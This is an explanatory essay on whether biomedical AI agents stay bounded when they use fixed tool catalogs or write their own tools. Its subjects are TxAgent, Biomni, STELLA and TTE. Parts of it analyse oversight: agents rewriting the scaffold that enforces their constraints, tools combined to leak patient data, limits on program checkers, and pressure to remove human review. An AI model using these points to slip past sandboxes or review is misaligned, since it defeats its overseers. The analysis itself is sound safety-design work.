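# Fixed tool catalogs and runtime tool creation in biomedical AI agents designed to stay narrow

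## Why limit an agent to a fixed set of reviewed tools?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It plans a step, calls outside software, reads the result, and repeats until it has an answer. In biomedicine, this software is usually a narrow tool, meaning that it does one specified job, such as querying a drug database or using a trained model to estimate whether a molecule is toxic. The orchestrator is the general language model that decides which tools to call and in what order. The tool catalog is the list of tools it may call, with their descriptions, code and versions.

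Some people who worry about general AI would like more systems to be built from narrow parts. One way to do this with an agent is to give it a fixed catalog of tools, which people review before anyone uses the agent and which the agent cannot change during use. A competent programmer can read a database query, but nobody can fully inspect what happens inside a large language model. Proponents hope that a general model will be somewhat more predictable if it can act only through readable programs. Many newer biomedical agents instead write their own tools while they work.

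### A drug question, from start to answer

TxAgent, from Marinka Zitnik's group at Harvard Medical School, is a good example of an agent with a fixed tool catalog. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (*TxAgent*, 2025) gave it 211 tools for questions about drugs and treatments. Its orchestrator is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, which they trained further on 378,027 examples of reasoning and tool use.

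One worked case is about whether a patient who takes Prozac for depression can also take Xolremdi, a drug for a rare immune disorder called WHIM syndrome.

TxAgent retrieves tool descriptions as it needs them instead of starting with all 211. The orchestrator writes a short description of the tools it needs, here ones that cover what a drug is for and when doctors should avoid it, and a separate retrieval model called ToolRAG returns the matching entries. The orchestrator then calls *get_indications* and *get_contraindications* for Xolremdi at the same time. The results confirm that Xolremdi treats WHIM syndrome and include a warning against combining it with drugs that depend on the enzyme CYP2D6 to clear them from the body, because Xolremdi inhibits that enzyme.

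It is still unclear whether the warning covers Prozac, so the orchestrator next calls *get_drug_interactions*. The result shows that CYP2D6 breaks down Prozac and that Prozac also inhibits this enzyme. The orchestrator concludes that Prozac would build up in the patient's body, and that the two drugs together could slow the clearance of any other medicine that relies on CYP2D6. It answers that the combination is unsuitable and calls the *Finish* tool to end the loop.

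Along with the answer, the user gets a trace of the reasoning, call and result at every step. This is useful when a paper describes a result inconsistently, as this paper does. In their account of the case, Gao and colleagues say Xolremdi raises the patient's exposure to Prozac, but in their closing discussion they say Prozac alters the metabolism of Xolremdi. These claims differ on which drug builds up. Anyone can check both by rerunning the calls listed in the trace and reading the drug label.

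In this case, the facts came from database lookups, and the language model combined them. A reviewer of the catalog therefore knows what TxAgent can access, but not whether the model will combine the facts correctly or what it will write in its final answer. A fixed catalog limits what the agent can do through its tools, but it does not constrain the model's reasoning.

### How the tools came to be

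A tool in this catalog is a short specification with two parts, a description and a mapping rule. The description gives the tool's name, purpose and arguments. For example, *get_active_ingredient_by_drug_name* requires a drug name and accepts an optional limit on the number of records. The mapping rule turns the orchestrator's call into a request to an outside database. One such rule searches the brand-name and generic-name fields of openFDA, the US drug regulator's public data service, and returns two sections of the label, on dosage and on how the manufacturer supplies the drug. A reviewer can confirm in a few minutes that the rule can do nothing else. Other tools query Open Targets, a database that links diseases to genes and proteins, or the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary of symptoms and signs.

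Language models wrote most of TxAgent's tool catalog. Gao and colleagues built a system called ToolGen, in which one agent summarises a database's documentation, a second turns the summary into tool specifications, and a third generates test cases and checks that the tools work. Human experts then reviewed and refined the tools by hand, looking for errors, tools with no meaningful use, and bad behaviour on unexpected inputs. The catalog is still fixed, because both the writing and the reviewing finished before the agent received its first question.

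The contents of the databases, however, keep changing. US regulators approved the cancer drug Bizengri in December 2024, a year after the training data of TxAgent's base model ends. TxAgent still reported the drug's approved uses correctly because *get_indications* fetched the current label. In a shorter account for general readers, Gao and Zitnik (2025) present access to new approvals, guidelines and safety alerts as a main advantage of the design. But a reviewer who approves a tool is approving a query without seeing the answers it will return in the future.

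In another case, about a boy with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, TxAgent called *get_drug_name_by_pediatric_use* and got nothing relevant. It went back to ToolRAG, found *get_pediatric_use_by_drug_name*, and used it to confirm that the drug Duvyzat is suitable for children over six. TxAgent could recover because the catalog already contained a second tool. Without one, it would have had to answer without the information, and Gao and colleagues list gaps in the catalog among the system's limitations.

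They also measured how much the tools contribute. On DrugPC, their set of 3,168 questions about drugs, TxAgent scored 93.8% in multiple-choice form with the full catalog and 78.4% with a tenth of it. On TreatmentPC, a set of 456 questions about choosing a treatment for a particular patient, its score fell from 86.8% to 71.7%. In a separate test, they kept the catalog's descriptions but had a language model make up the tools' outputs from its own knowledge. Accuracy on DrugPC fell to 72.7% when that model was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Narrow tools therefore seem worth having for accuracy alone, even without considering safety.

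These numbers need two qualifications. First, the catalog suited the test, because Gao and colleagues built the treatment questions from the regulator's own documents, which many of the tools also read. Second, the general part of the system matters about as much as the narrow part. When they retrained the model to make calls without writing out its reasoning first, accuracy on DrugPC fell to 71.5%. TxAgent's tools are narrow, but a general model runs the system, and it would be wrong to call TxAgent narrow without mentioning that.

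### The case for narrow systems

The fullest statement of the case, Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), predates agents of this kind. Drexler proposed thinking of advanced AI as a growing collection of services, rather than the common picture of a single mind with goals of its own. Each service performs a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a part. Together the services could do everything a general AI could, but no single one would need broad goals or the ability to rewrite itself.

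Much of Drexler's argument rests on separating a system's development from its use. A translation service, for example, does not need to include the tools for building translation services. If a separate process builds the product and the product then stays fixed, engineers can test it at length before release, compare it with rival versions, and reuse the parts that have proved reliable. They can also control it without understanding its internal workings, by restricting its information, its computing power and its ability to change. A fixed tool catalog is meant to provide these benefits, which depend on people using the same system that engineers tested.

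Drexler takes biomedical research as a test case, starting from Nate Soares's worry that a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on, since nothing in the instruction forbids it. Drexler answers that nobody would sensibly assign "cure cancer" as a single task. Developing even one therapy takes many separate skills, which different systems could supply while people keep control of money, animal and human experiments, and clinical use. Law and institutional rules already require human oversight in those areas, so he counts it as part of the task.

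Aguirre (2023) makes a more political demand in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay last revised in March 2025. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, treats artificial general intelligence as the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. He argues that systems with a high degree of all three are highly risky, and that nobody should build them until their makers can guarantee that they are secure. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he proposes that people instead keep building many other forms of AI, and the institutions to manage them, as long as AI remains a human tool.

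Drexler mostly predicts that services will make risky agents unnecessary, whereas Aguirre wants society to refuse to build them. Their advice for designing a biomedical agent is similar, but both are interested in limits on whole systems, and a frozen catalog limits only the tools. It restricts the orchestrator's autonomy but does very little to limit its generality.

### Will tools stay tools?

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, makes the main objection in his essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He uses "agent" in a stronger sense than the description of TxAgent above, to mean a system that learns by acting and that acts without a person approving each step. He contrasts it with a "tool AI", which only supplies information for people to act on. He thinks agent AIs will outcompete tool AIs, for two reasons.

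One is economic. If a human check takes up a share *h* of the time in a process, speeding up the rest can't make the whole process more than 1/*h* times faster. In Branwen's example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading program. However fast the program becomes, the firm can never trade more than twice as fast as it does now, and a rival that removes the overseer will beat it. People also tend to check less as they come to trust a system, so the human in the loop may not provide much safety.

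The other reason is that being able to choose actions makes a system more intelligent. It can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a hard case, and which outside software or databases to use, all of which make it better even at pure prediction. Branwen adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act, in which case it is just a tool. Nearly the same argument applies to catalogs. An agent that may write its own tools can always decline to write any, so it should never do worse than the same agent with a frozen list. But Branwen's proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting does not help. Likewise, an agent that can write tools needs enough data to learn when a new tool does not help. Otherwise, it may write a poor tool when the catalog already has a good one, and do worse than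 it would have with the frozen list.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a newer version of the economic point. It says that companies are trying to make their systems more agentic because users want it. It also says that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven, whether or not its engineers want that. If that is right, it is a problem for the orchestrator, but it is hard to see how it could be one for a database query.

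Drexler replies that customers pay for services, and that once there is a general ability to develop new services, a self-modifying agent adds little. He partly concedes the objection about speed, since he expects competition to push people out of decision-making in missile defence and financial trading. He does not expect this for slower, more important decisions, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also propose excellent options, and a person can choose among them without losing much time.

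For medicine this seems about right, and Branwen's own arithmetic can support it. If the slow steps are laboratory experiments and clinical trials, the hours someone spends reviewing a tool are a small *h*, and a firm that skips the review gains little. The reply is weaker on intelligence, because it relies on somebody continuing to develop new services. Drexler himself says that demand for new services calls for a general ability to extend what the systems can do, and he concedes that no bright line separates safe services from unsafe agents. He was defending a list that grows through a development process outside the systems in use, whereas an agent that writes a tool in the middle of a task brings that process back inside them.

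### A growing catalog, and two questions

The growth of TxAgent's own catalog, ToolUniverse, since the 2025 paper shows how strong the demand for more tools is. In February 2026 the project's index, *Available Tools*, gave a total of 1,250 tools, almost six times the original 211, although the page's opening line still had "over 600". A reviewer would therefore want to know which version of the catalog they were approving.

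The kinds of tools have changed too. In the index, 152 entries look up US drug labels, much like those in the Prozac case, and others query databases of proteins, genetic variants and clinical trials. But 52 entries are listed under "AgenticTool", with names such as *HypothesisGenerator* and *DrugOptimizationAgent* that do not sound narrow. One is called *UnifiedToolGenerator*. If it does what its name suggests, an agent with access to it could work from a fixed list and still end up with tools that nobody had reviewed.

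Other biomedical agents, including Biomni and STELLA, routinely write their own tools. Does the limit that Drexler and Aguirre wanted still hold when an agent can do this? If not, how much performance do designers give up by keeping the catalog fixed?

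## How does a biomedical agent write a tool or fit a model?

Biomedical agents go beyond a reviewed tool catalog in four ways. The mildest is to write code that joins existing tools. An agent can also write a disposable tool, which it discards after one task, or a persistent tool, which it stores and calls again on later tasks. Finally, it can fit a model by estimating a predictor's parameters from data, so the predictor's behavior depends on the data as well as the code.

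*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), distinguishes agents that update the language model's parameters from agents that update the scaffold around it, meaning its prompts, memory, tools and control logic. It describes scaffold changes as typically faster and easier to reverse. All the agents below change only their scaffold, so what an agent can do may change while its language model stays the same.

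### Joining tools with code

Biomni, a biomedical agent developed at Stanford University with several partners, writes code for almost everything it does. Huang, Zhang and colleagues first described it in a preprint, *Biomni* (2025), and *Science* published a version in July 2026. Stanford University's *Meet Biomni* (2026) reports that more than 10,000 labs use a prototype.

To build the catalog, Huang and colleagues had a language model go through 100 recent papers in each of the 25 subject categories of bioRxiv, a biology preprint server, and list the tasks, software and databases each paper's research needed. They cut the tasks down to about 1,900 that came up often, then removed duplicates and trivial tasks. Scientists worked with coding agents to build 150 tools for the most specialised of the remaining tasks. Each tool had to have documentation and pass a test case, and human experts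 verified the tools.

Up to this point, Biomni resembles TxAgent. But Huang and colleagues also added 105 general software packages and 59 databases, and they let the orchestrator write programs instead of only filling in the arguments of a listed tool.

The orchestrator first drafts a numbered plan, and a second language model picks the tools, packages and datasets that seem relevant. The orchestrator then writes a program in Python, R or Bash, runs it, reads the output and revises the plan. A program can call a tool inside a loop, run several calls in parallel, or call a second tool only if the first returns something unusual. On eight research tasks, Biomni scored an average of 20.4% higher, in relative terms, than a version of itself that chained its actions one at a time instead of planning in code.

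Depending on the task, Biomni took 6 to 24 steps on average and used 0 to 4 of its 150 verified specialised tools, along with 1 to 8 software packages. Approving a package permits much more than approving a narrow tool. Scanpy, a Python package for single-cell data, contains many functions, and a program can combine them in any order.

Even Biomni's database lookups are less transparent than TxAgent's. Biomni has one function for each of the large online databases, which passes a plain-English question to a language model that writes the query. A reviewer can read TxAgent's query template in advance, but for Biomni can read only the instructions for producing a query.

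The catalog also has more than one version. Technology Networks' *AI Co-Scientist Created To Accelerate Biomedical Research*, a republished Stanford announcement, repeats the count of 150 tools, 105 packages and 59 databases. Refractor's *First 'co-scientist' agent set to rapidly accelerate biomedical discoveries* gives 82 tools, 108 packages and 68 databases, taken from Biomni's website at launch.

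### Code for a single task

Much of the code Biomni writes is disposable by design. The checklist for new tools included a rule against building one for any job that a few lines of generated code could do. The agent writes those lines whenever it needs them.

In one case study, a researcher gave Biomni 458 Excel files of glucose and temperature readings from 30 people who had worn sensors, and asked whether the files contained meaningful patterns in body heat. The files had different formats and inconsistent labels. Biomni wrote and ran code for a ten-step analysis. It inferred when people had eaten from spikes in their glucose, extracted the temperature readings before and after each meal, adjusted for differences between people, and summarised the results. Technology Networks reports that this took 40 minutes. Jure Leskovec, the paper's senior author, estimates that a person would have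 needed 60 hours or more.

The analysis found that temperature rose by an average of 2.19 °C after a meal, with individual values from −0.11 °C to 15.56 °C. The summary of findings describes this as core body temperature, but according to the methods section, the sensors measured skin temperature. Core temperature does not rise by 15 °C after a meal, so at least some of the values must have another cause, such as a sensor warming up after the wearer put it on. Whatever checks the program contained did not keep this number out of the summary, and it went from there into the preprint.

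Biomni checks its code by running it, and if the program crashes, the orchestrator reads the error and tries again. *A Research Agent for All Biology*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a further check, in which a separate copy of the language model Claude 4 Sonnet judges whether the agent followed a proper procedure to get each intermediate output or made it up. If the output fails this check, the agent has to repeat the step. The check is probably better at catching invented results than poor choices, such as a bad rule for spotting a meal.

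Both checks happen after the code has run, and human review comes later still. The clinical reference service epocrates reports that Biomni's makers want a scientist to verify its work. In one long analysis, Biomni kept its code, figures and logs in an organised folder, which makes that verification possible. But the published loop has no step for a person to approve a program before it runs.

### Tools that stay

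A mistake in a disposable program affects one task. A persistent tool carries its mistakes into later tasks along with its benefits.

Huang and colleagues left Biomni's ability to find and add tools by itself to future work. STELLA (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an agent from Princeton and Stanford whose team overlaps with Biomni's, already does this. It consists of four language-model agents. A Manager Agent breaks a research goal into steps, a Dev Agent writes and runs the code for each step, and a Critic Agent reads the results and points out weaknesses. If the Critic Agent finds that STELLA lacks an ability, the Manager Agent calls a Tool Creation Agent to supply it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro runs the Manager and the Critic, while Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet runs the other two, so the code and the criticism come from different models.

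STELLA's Tool Creation Agent searches existing resources, builds a new tool, tests it and adds it to a store that Jin and colleagues call the Tool Ocean. The store holds functions for querying databases such as PubMed, interfaces to large biological models such as AlphaFold 3, and custom analysis scripts. STELLA also keeps a Template Library of plans that have worked, which it draws on for similar problems.

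Jin and colleagues write that the agent tests and validates new tools, but they do not describe the tests or say what counts as passing. Human experts and laboratory results can provide feedback, but the agent does not have to wait for either.

A persistent tool may get even less checking than this. *CAR* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a general-purpose agent that adds a tool to its pool as soon as it has written the code, so the first use is in effect the test. In the paper's example, the agent needs the 100th Fibonacci number. Its first function hits a recursion limit and crashes, so it writes a more efficient one, which it uses and then calls again for the user's next question. The tools run in short-lived containers with restricted network access, and a separate component looks for failures afterwards. This approach works reasonably well for a function that crashes, but a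 wrong formula for a drug dose would usually run without an error.

### Test-Time Tool Evolution, step by step

*Beyond Static Tools* (Lu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) gives a much more explicit procedure for growing a tool library during use, called Test-Time Tool Evolution (TTE). To solve as many problems as possible with a small library, TTE tries to maximise the number of correct solutions minus λ|*L*|, where |*L*| is the number of tools in the library and λ sets how heavily size counts. Finding the best possible library would take too much computation, so TTE updates the library one problem at a time.

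Lu and colleagues tested TTE on physics, chemistry, mathematics and materials science. The drug calculation below uses invented figures and only illustrates how the same steps would handle a biomedical question. A patient weighs 70 kg and has 40 mg of a drug in each litre of blood plasma. The drug spreads through a volume of 0.7 litres per kilogram of body weight, and the body clears the drug from 70 ml of plasma per minute. How long will the concentration take to fall to 10 mg per litre?

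1. A language model splits the problem into computations. Here there are four: find the total volume (0.7 × 70 = 49 litres), convert the clearance to litres per hour (4.2), find the half-life, and find how long the concentration takes to fall from 40 to 10.
2. TTE searches the library for a tool for each computation. It turns the descriptions into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and compares them by cosine similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. If the best match reaches a threshold, TTE reuses that tool. Suppose the threshold is 0.75 and three of the computations find good matches. For the half-life, the closest tool is a physics function for radioactive decay, which scores only 0.65.
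3. A language model writes the missing tool as a Python function, with a description of its inputs and units and a small test example. The half-life is ln 2 × volume ÷ clearance, or 0.693 × 49 ÷ 4.2, which is 8.1 hours.
4. TTE checks that the function is valid Python, that it runs, and that it is valid for its scientific domain. If it fails any of these checks, TTE does not store it, and the language model falls back on reasoning directly or writing a one-off program.
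5. TTE splits the new function into smaller ones that later problems are more likely to need. One divides clearance by volume to get the rate at which the body eliminates the drug. The other divides ln 2 by that rate.
6. TTE compares each small function with the library and rejects it if its similarity to any stored tool is above 0.8. Dividing ln 2 by a rate is almost exactly what the radioactive-decay function does. TTE therefore discards the new version and adds one to the old tool's usage count. It stores the elimination-rate function.
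7. If the library now holds more than 500 tools, TTE deletes some that it has rarely used.
8. TTE runs the whole chain. A fall from 40 to 10 takes two half-lives, so the answer is 16.2 hours.

The duplicate check controls only what TTE stores. The half-life function from step 3 still runs in step 8, although TTE has added only part of it to the library.

Suppose the new function had ignored the unit conversion and divided by 70 instead of 4.2. The code would still be valid, run, and return a positive number of hours. But the half-life would be 29 minutes and the final answer just under an hour, and a doctor who relied on it might give the next dose far too early. Of the three checks in step 4, only the one for domain validity could catch this error, and Lu and colleagues say very little about what that check involves.

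The test example may not help much, because the same model writes both the function and its test. The published prompt also includes an instruction to *simulate* running the code and write down the result, although Lu and colleagues say they ran their experiments in a sandbox with time limits. In one of their worked examples, TTE writes a function for the volume of a mole of gas. With the given inputs, the printed function would return about 137 litres, but the trace shows 13.738 litres. The final answer in the trace, 169 grams per mole, is correct but does not follow from that number. This may be a misprint, but it is also the kind of error to expect when a model predicts a program's output instead of running it.

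Lu and colleagues used a stricter test for the library of 925 tools that they released, keeping a function only if it had helped to reach the known correct answer. This test requires known answers, which a researcher with a new question does not have. It also depends on those answers being right. Another of their worked examples asks how much silver a current of 8.46 amperes deposits on a tray in eight hours. Faraday's law gives about 272 grams, but Lu and colleagues list the correct answer as 33.98 grams, which is roughly what the current would deposit in one hour. They count TTE's answer of 31.6 grams as correct and a simpler version's answer of 285.6 grams as wrong, although the second is much closer to the true value. If TTE used an answer like this to decide which functions to keep, it would keep the wrong functions.

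People reviewed the released library before publication to make sure it contained no tools with harmful applications, but TTE itself has no step for a person to review a new tool before it runs.

Lu and colleagues also argue that the library's growth is limited. They model its size *L* as d*L*/d*t* = *g*(1 − *L*/*K*) − *pL*, where *g* is the maximum rate at which the agent writes new tools, *K* is the size at which the library would have no gaps left to fill, and *p* is the rate at which TTE deletes old tools. The size settles at *gK*/(*g* + *pK*). At that size the agent still adds tools as fast as TTE deletes them, so a library that has stayed at 400 tools for months may contain few of the 400 that someone examined earlier.

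### Making the tool before anyone needs it

*LLM Agents Making Agent Tools* (Wölflein, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) describes ToolMaker, which converts a paper's code repository into a function that an agent can call. ToolMaker finishes the conversion before any agent uses the function. The motivation is that researchers increasingly publish the code behind their papers, but many people in medicine and biology lack the technical skills to install and run it.

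To use ToolMaker, a person supplies a short description of the task, the address of the code repository, and a list of inputs with an example value for each. An agent running on GPT-4o installs the repository in a fresh Docker container, a kind of sandbox. ToolMaker records every command that changes the container so that anyone can rebuild the environment. The agent then explores the code, and the language model plans and writes the function.

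Next, ToolMaker runs the function on the example inputs, and a language model judges whether the output is plausible and free of error messages. If not, an agent investigates the cause, the model rewrites the function, and ToolMaker tries again from a clean copy of the environment. This costs $0.94 per tool on average.

The person does not supply the correct output for the example, so the judge can only check whether the tool's output is plausible. Wölflein and colleagues tested the finished tools more strictly. They set 15 tasks, most of them medical, and prepared 42 further sets of inputs with 124 automated tests, which ToolMaker could not use while writing the tools. A tool counted as correct only if it passed all its tests. ToolMaker got 12 of the 15 tools right, while OpenHands, a general software engineering agent, got 3.

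In one of the failures, ToolMaker's judge accepted a tool for analysing protein sequences after one round of correction. The tool then failed on a sequence with a mask token, a placeholder for a hidden part of the sequence, because the example had not included one. When Wölflein and colleagues added a mask token to the example and ran ToolMaker again, the new tool passed all the tests. So the choice of example has a good deal of influence over whether the tool works.

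The 80% success rate is probably higher than it would be for repositories in general, because Wölflein and colleagues chose only ones they had managed to install and use themselves. They also say that passing the tests does not guarantee correctness, and that clinical research would need further validation by experts in the field. ToolMaker makes such validation possible because it produces a rebuildable container and one function, which people could review and freeze like any other catalog entry. Wölflein and colleagues, however, hope that agents will eventually expand their toolsets at runtime.

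### Fitting a model

STELLA's main worked example is about why tumours become resistant to chemotherapy. The Dev Agent first ran a script to compare gene activity in tumour samples from before treatment and after relapse. The Critic Agent replied that the result was correct but not useful, because it described what had changed without explaining what controlled the change. It asked for the "keystone" gene.

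STELLA had no tool for this, so the Tool Creation Agent built a virtual perturbation screen. In a laboratory perturbation screen, researchers alter many genes and record how the cells respond. The virtual version replaces the cells with State, an existing model that predicts those responses. The screen identified MTF1, a protein that controls the activity of other genes, as the main regulator of resistance. STELLA then saved the sequence of steps in its Template Library.

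Jin and colleagues report no laboratory experiment to confirm the role of MTF1. They also leave it unclear whether the agent trained State further on the tumour data, which would make the screen a new predictor, or only wrote code to query State as it was. The agent may have done further training, since they list model training among the Dev Agent's jobs.

A clearer case is a ToolMaker tool that takes scanned tissue slides and a table of clinical data, extracts numerical features from the images, and trains a classifier to predict a biomarker, a measurable sign of disease. ToolMaker needed nine rounds of correction to write the tool, which then passed all its tests. A person could review and freeze this tool, but every call with new slides would still produce a new classifier that nobody had reviewed. Wölflein and colleagues also report that a tool for training nnU-Net, a system that outlines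 structures in medical scans, failed every test.

Biomni also fits models, using standard packages. A scientist gave it data from 336,162 cell nuclei from the developing skeletons of human embryos and asked which genes control the formation of different skeletal cells. One of the ten stages of its analysis ran GRNBoost2, a program that learns to predict each gene's activity from the activity of possible regulators. The package was already widely used, but the gene network it produced depended on this dataset and on how Biomni had already processed it. For example, when code failed during the five-hour run, Biomni worked on smaller samples of the data while it fixed the problem.

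The network reproduced known relationships around RUNX2, a gene important in bone formation. Biomni also reported AUTS2, ZFHX3 and PBX1 as newly discovered regulators. Huang and colleagues note in the text that PBX1 is already a well-established regulator of the skeleton, but their figure caption lists it among genes with no previous link to skeletal development.

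## Is the design still bounded once the agent may write tools?

A bounded design is a system with a stated limit on what it can do, which somebody established before use and which holds during use. People who call a biomedical agent bounded may have any of four limits in mind:

- By list: the agent may call only these functions.
- By reach: whatever the agent runs can touch only these files, networks and instruments, and can use only this much computing power.
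- By subject: the agent works only in one field, such as drug treatment.
- By process: no tool enters the catalog until a reviewer has approved it.

An agent can satisfy one of these four conditions and fail the others. For example, a program on a computer with no network connection is tightly limited in what it can reach but not in what subjects it can cover. TxAgent, which has 211 reviewed tools for drug questions, is a fair first test because it seems to satisfy all four, but its limits are weaker than they look.

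### What a frozen list leaves open

Reviewing each of TxAgent's 211 tools does not cover everything the agent can do with them. If the agent makes three calls and may reuse tools, there are 211³ = 9,393,931 possible sequences. At one minute each, reviewing them would take about 78 years of full-time work. This count ignores the arguments, and if every call took one of a thousand drug names, the total would be about 9.4 quadrillion. The later ToolUniverse catalog has 1,250 tools, about six times as many as TxAgent, but it allows almost 2 billion three-call sequences, roughly 208 times as many.

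How much this matters depends on what the reviewer wants to guarantee. Some guarantees that hold for each tool also hold for any sequence of tools. If every tool only reads public records and changes nothing, then no sequence of them can change anything, so reviewing the 211 tools individually is enough to establish this for all nine million sequences.

But tools that each seem harmless can still breach confidentiality when combined. Suppose a hospital adds one tool that reads patient records and another that searches the medical literature on an outside website. Together they let the agent copy a patient's details into a search query and send them out of the hospital. To find this problem, the reviewer has to consider pairs of tools, and 213 tools make 45,369 ordered pairs. It would be less work to label the tools that read private data and the tools that send text out, and then block any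 run that uses the first kind before the second. But this rule is an additional limit that the tool list does not include.

Drexler's case for narrow services relies on stable, well-tested parts. He grants that such parts can implement fully general mechanisms, and that some configurations could behave in unexpected and harmful ways. He expects developers to notice and avoid these configurations, and he thinks this is easier than confining an agent that rewrites itself. That is plausible when engineers choose the configuration, but in TxAgent the orchestrator chooses a new one for every question.

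The list also covers only part of what an agent does. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) describes an agent as a control structure together with a language model, its context (prompts and memory) and a set of tools. The agent can act by using a tool or by writing anything it can express in natural language. Freezing the catalog fixes the tools but doesn't limit what the agent can write. TxAgent, for example, could still write a program for the reader to run.

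Finally, the tools can change while the list stays the same. Most of TxAgent's tools send requests to servers run by other people, who can replace the software as well as the data. If a tool sends molecules to a remote toxicity predictor and the operator installs a new model, the tool's name, description and code stay the same, but the reviewer's tests no longer apply. Drexler points out that each released version of an AI system can be a fixed piece of software, but people who call a remote service do not have a copy of that version, so they cannot keep it fixed.

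Some of Biomni's data is more stable than TxAgent's because Huang and colleagues downloaded the databases that had no web interface and stored them locally as tables, which stay the same until somebody replaces them. Biomni's large online databases can still change, as TxAgent's can.

### A catalog with an interpreter in it

Freezing the tool catalog limits an agent much less if one of the tools can run code. A code interpreter takes a program as text and runs it. In a catalog it looks like any other tool, with a name such as *run_python*, a description and one argument. TxAgent's *get_active_ingredient_by_drug_name* also needs only one piece of text, but that text just selects a record, while the text given to *run_python* determines what the tool does.

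A reviewer who approves *run_python* approves every Python program that fits in the available memory and time. The frozen catalog still has the same number of entries, but the only real limit left is on what those programs can access.

A reviewer can check for this problem by asking whether an entry's argument selects from behaviours the reviewer has already seen or describes a new one. The problem is less obvious in some entries than in *run_python*. A tool that installs software packages brings in outside code, and a tool that passes a request to another language model may do something different each time. A database that accepts free-form queries is an intermediate case, because a query can combine records in ways nobody foresaw but can do only what the query language and the database's permissions allow.

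Biomni deliberately includes an interpreter. Huang and colleagues argue that biological software "cannot always be simplified into static functions", so they let the agent run its own programs. These can combine calls to the verified tools with operations on raw data that no predefined function covers. In their tests, for tasks such as labelling cell types from gene activity, the agent made little use of databases and relied mostly on code that called general software packages.

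If Biomni's designers froze its catalog and recorded the exact version of every tool, package and database, the agent could still write the program that analysed the body-temperature data. That program needed little more than Python and packages for spreadsheets and statistics. Fixed versions would help other people reproduce the result, but they would not limit which programs the agent writes. For a list of tools to set a real limit, the designers would have to remove the interpreter. The agent would then also lose most of the software packages, because it uses them through code.

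### Can a checker read every program first?

A checker could perhaps inspect each program the agent writes before it runs, but Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, limits what such a checker can achieve. By this theorem, if a question is about what a program does rather than how its text looks, and the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, then no single procedure can answer it correctly for every program.

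No checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether it can ever recommend a dose above 100 mg. If such a checker existed, we could use it to find out whether any program *P* finishes. We would write a new program that runs *P*, discards its output, and then recommends 500 mg. The new program recommends the overdose if and only if *P* finishes, so checking it would show whether *P* finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for all programs.

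Reviewing programs can still work, because the theorem only rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, and a reviewer usually has a particular program to judge. For example, a reviewer can easily see what a template does if it only puts a drug name into a web request. Designers can also require every tool to take a similarly simple form.

A checker can also avoid passing bad tools if it may return "cannot tell" and the system refuses every program the checker cannot clear, but some good tools will be rejected too. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2003, is an extreme example. As Ren and colleagues describe it, the machine rewrites its own code only when it can prove mathematically that the change will increase its expected utility. Rice's theorem does not forbid this, because the machine can skip any change for which it finds no proof.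 But a proof that a change increases expected utility does not show that the machine will stay within a limit.

Some limits can be enforced without predicting what a program will do. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever try to open a network connection, but in a sandbox the operating system can refuse the connection when the program attempts it. The operating system cannot detect a wrong dose, so somebody has to check the formula and, for a fitted model, the data as well.

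The theorem also applies to programs that people write before release, so the advantage of a frozen catalog is practical. The list is finite, and reviewers can spend weeks on a difficult tool and leave it out if they are still unsure. An agent mid-task needs its tool immediately and may need another a minute later.

### What happens to each limit

Limiting the agent to a list of tools fails almost by definition, because a list completed before use cannot include a tool that the agent writes afterwards. In the notation of Gao, Geng and colleagues, a self-evolving strategy *f* takes the agent system Π, the record τ of what it did on a task, and the feedback *r*, and returns a new system, *f*(Π, τ, *r*) = Π′, whose tools *W*′ may differ from the original tools *W*. The objective is to find the *f* with the highest total performance over a series of tasks. Keeping the agent bounded would require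 an added condition, for example that reviewers have approved every tool in *W*′, but a strategy that ignores this condition may well score higher.

Gao, Geng and colleagues' definition of a self-evolving agent is a poor test of whether an agent is bounded. It counts only changes that persist and affect how the agent acts later, so it includes the tools that STELLA stores but excludes Biomni's disposable programs. An unreviewed program can read the wrong file whether or not the agent keeps it. A stored tool at least gives a reviewer something to examine before the agent uses it again.

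A fixed list can still bound an agent that writes tools if designers freeze a set of small building blocks and let the agent combine them only in a simple language that cannot run arbitrary code. Each new tool is then a saved combination of approved calls that the agent could already have made one at a time. This restores the guarantees of a frozen catalog, but it keeps the catalog's problem with combinations of approved calls. It also rules out much of what Biomni and STELLA write.

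A limit on what the agent can reach is more likely to hold, because it does not depend on which program is running. If the sandbox contains no patient records, no program in it can read any. Drexler makes the same point about opaque AI components, which cannot pass on information they do not have, however they encode their messages.

This limit holds only if the agent cannot change the barrier. Ren and colleagues note that the scaffold around the language model, which includes the tools, also enforces constraints. An agent that may rewrite its scaffold freely can therefore remove those constraints while adding tools. Designers can avoid this by running the agent's code on a separate machine, or in a container whose settings the agent cannot edit.

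If an agent can write its own tools, its designers also have to reconsider permissions that were reasonable for narrow tools. For example, a reviewed tool might connect to a database of patient records and return only the number of patients with a given diagnosis. The tool needs permission to read the records, but the agent sees only the number. If the agent can write its own programs with the same permission, it can read every record. The permission is the same as before, but it was acceptable only because the tool limited what the agent could see.

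Network access is a similar problem. Biomni queries online databases such as ClinVar, a collection of human genetic variants, and searches the literature through PubMed and Google, so cutting off the network would make it much less useful. Allowing only listed addresses is a compromise, but a program can still put private data into a query to one of them, and the sandbox would let it through.

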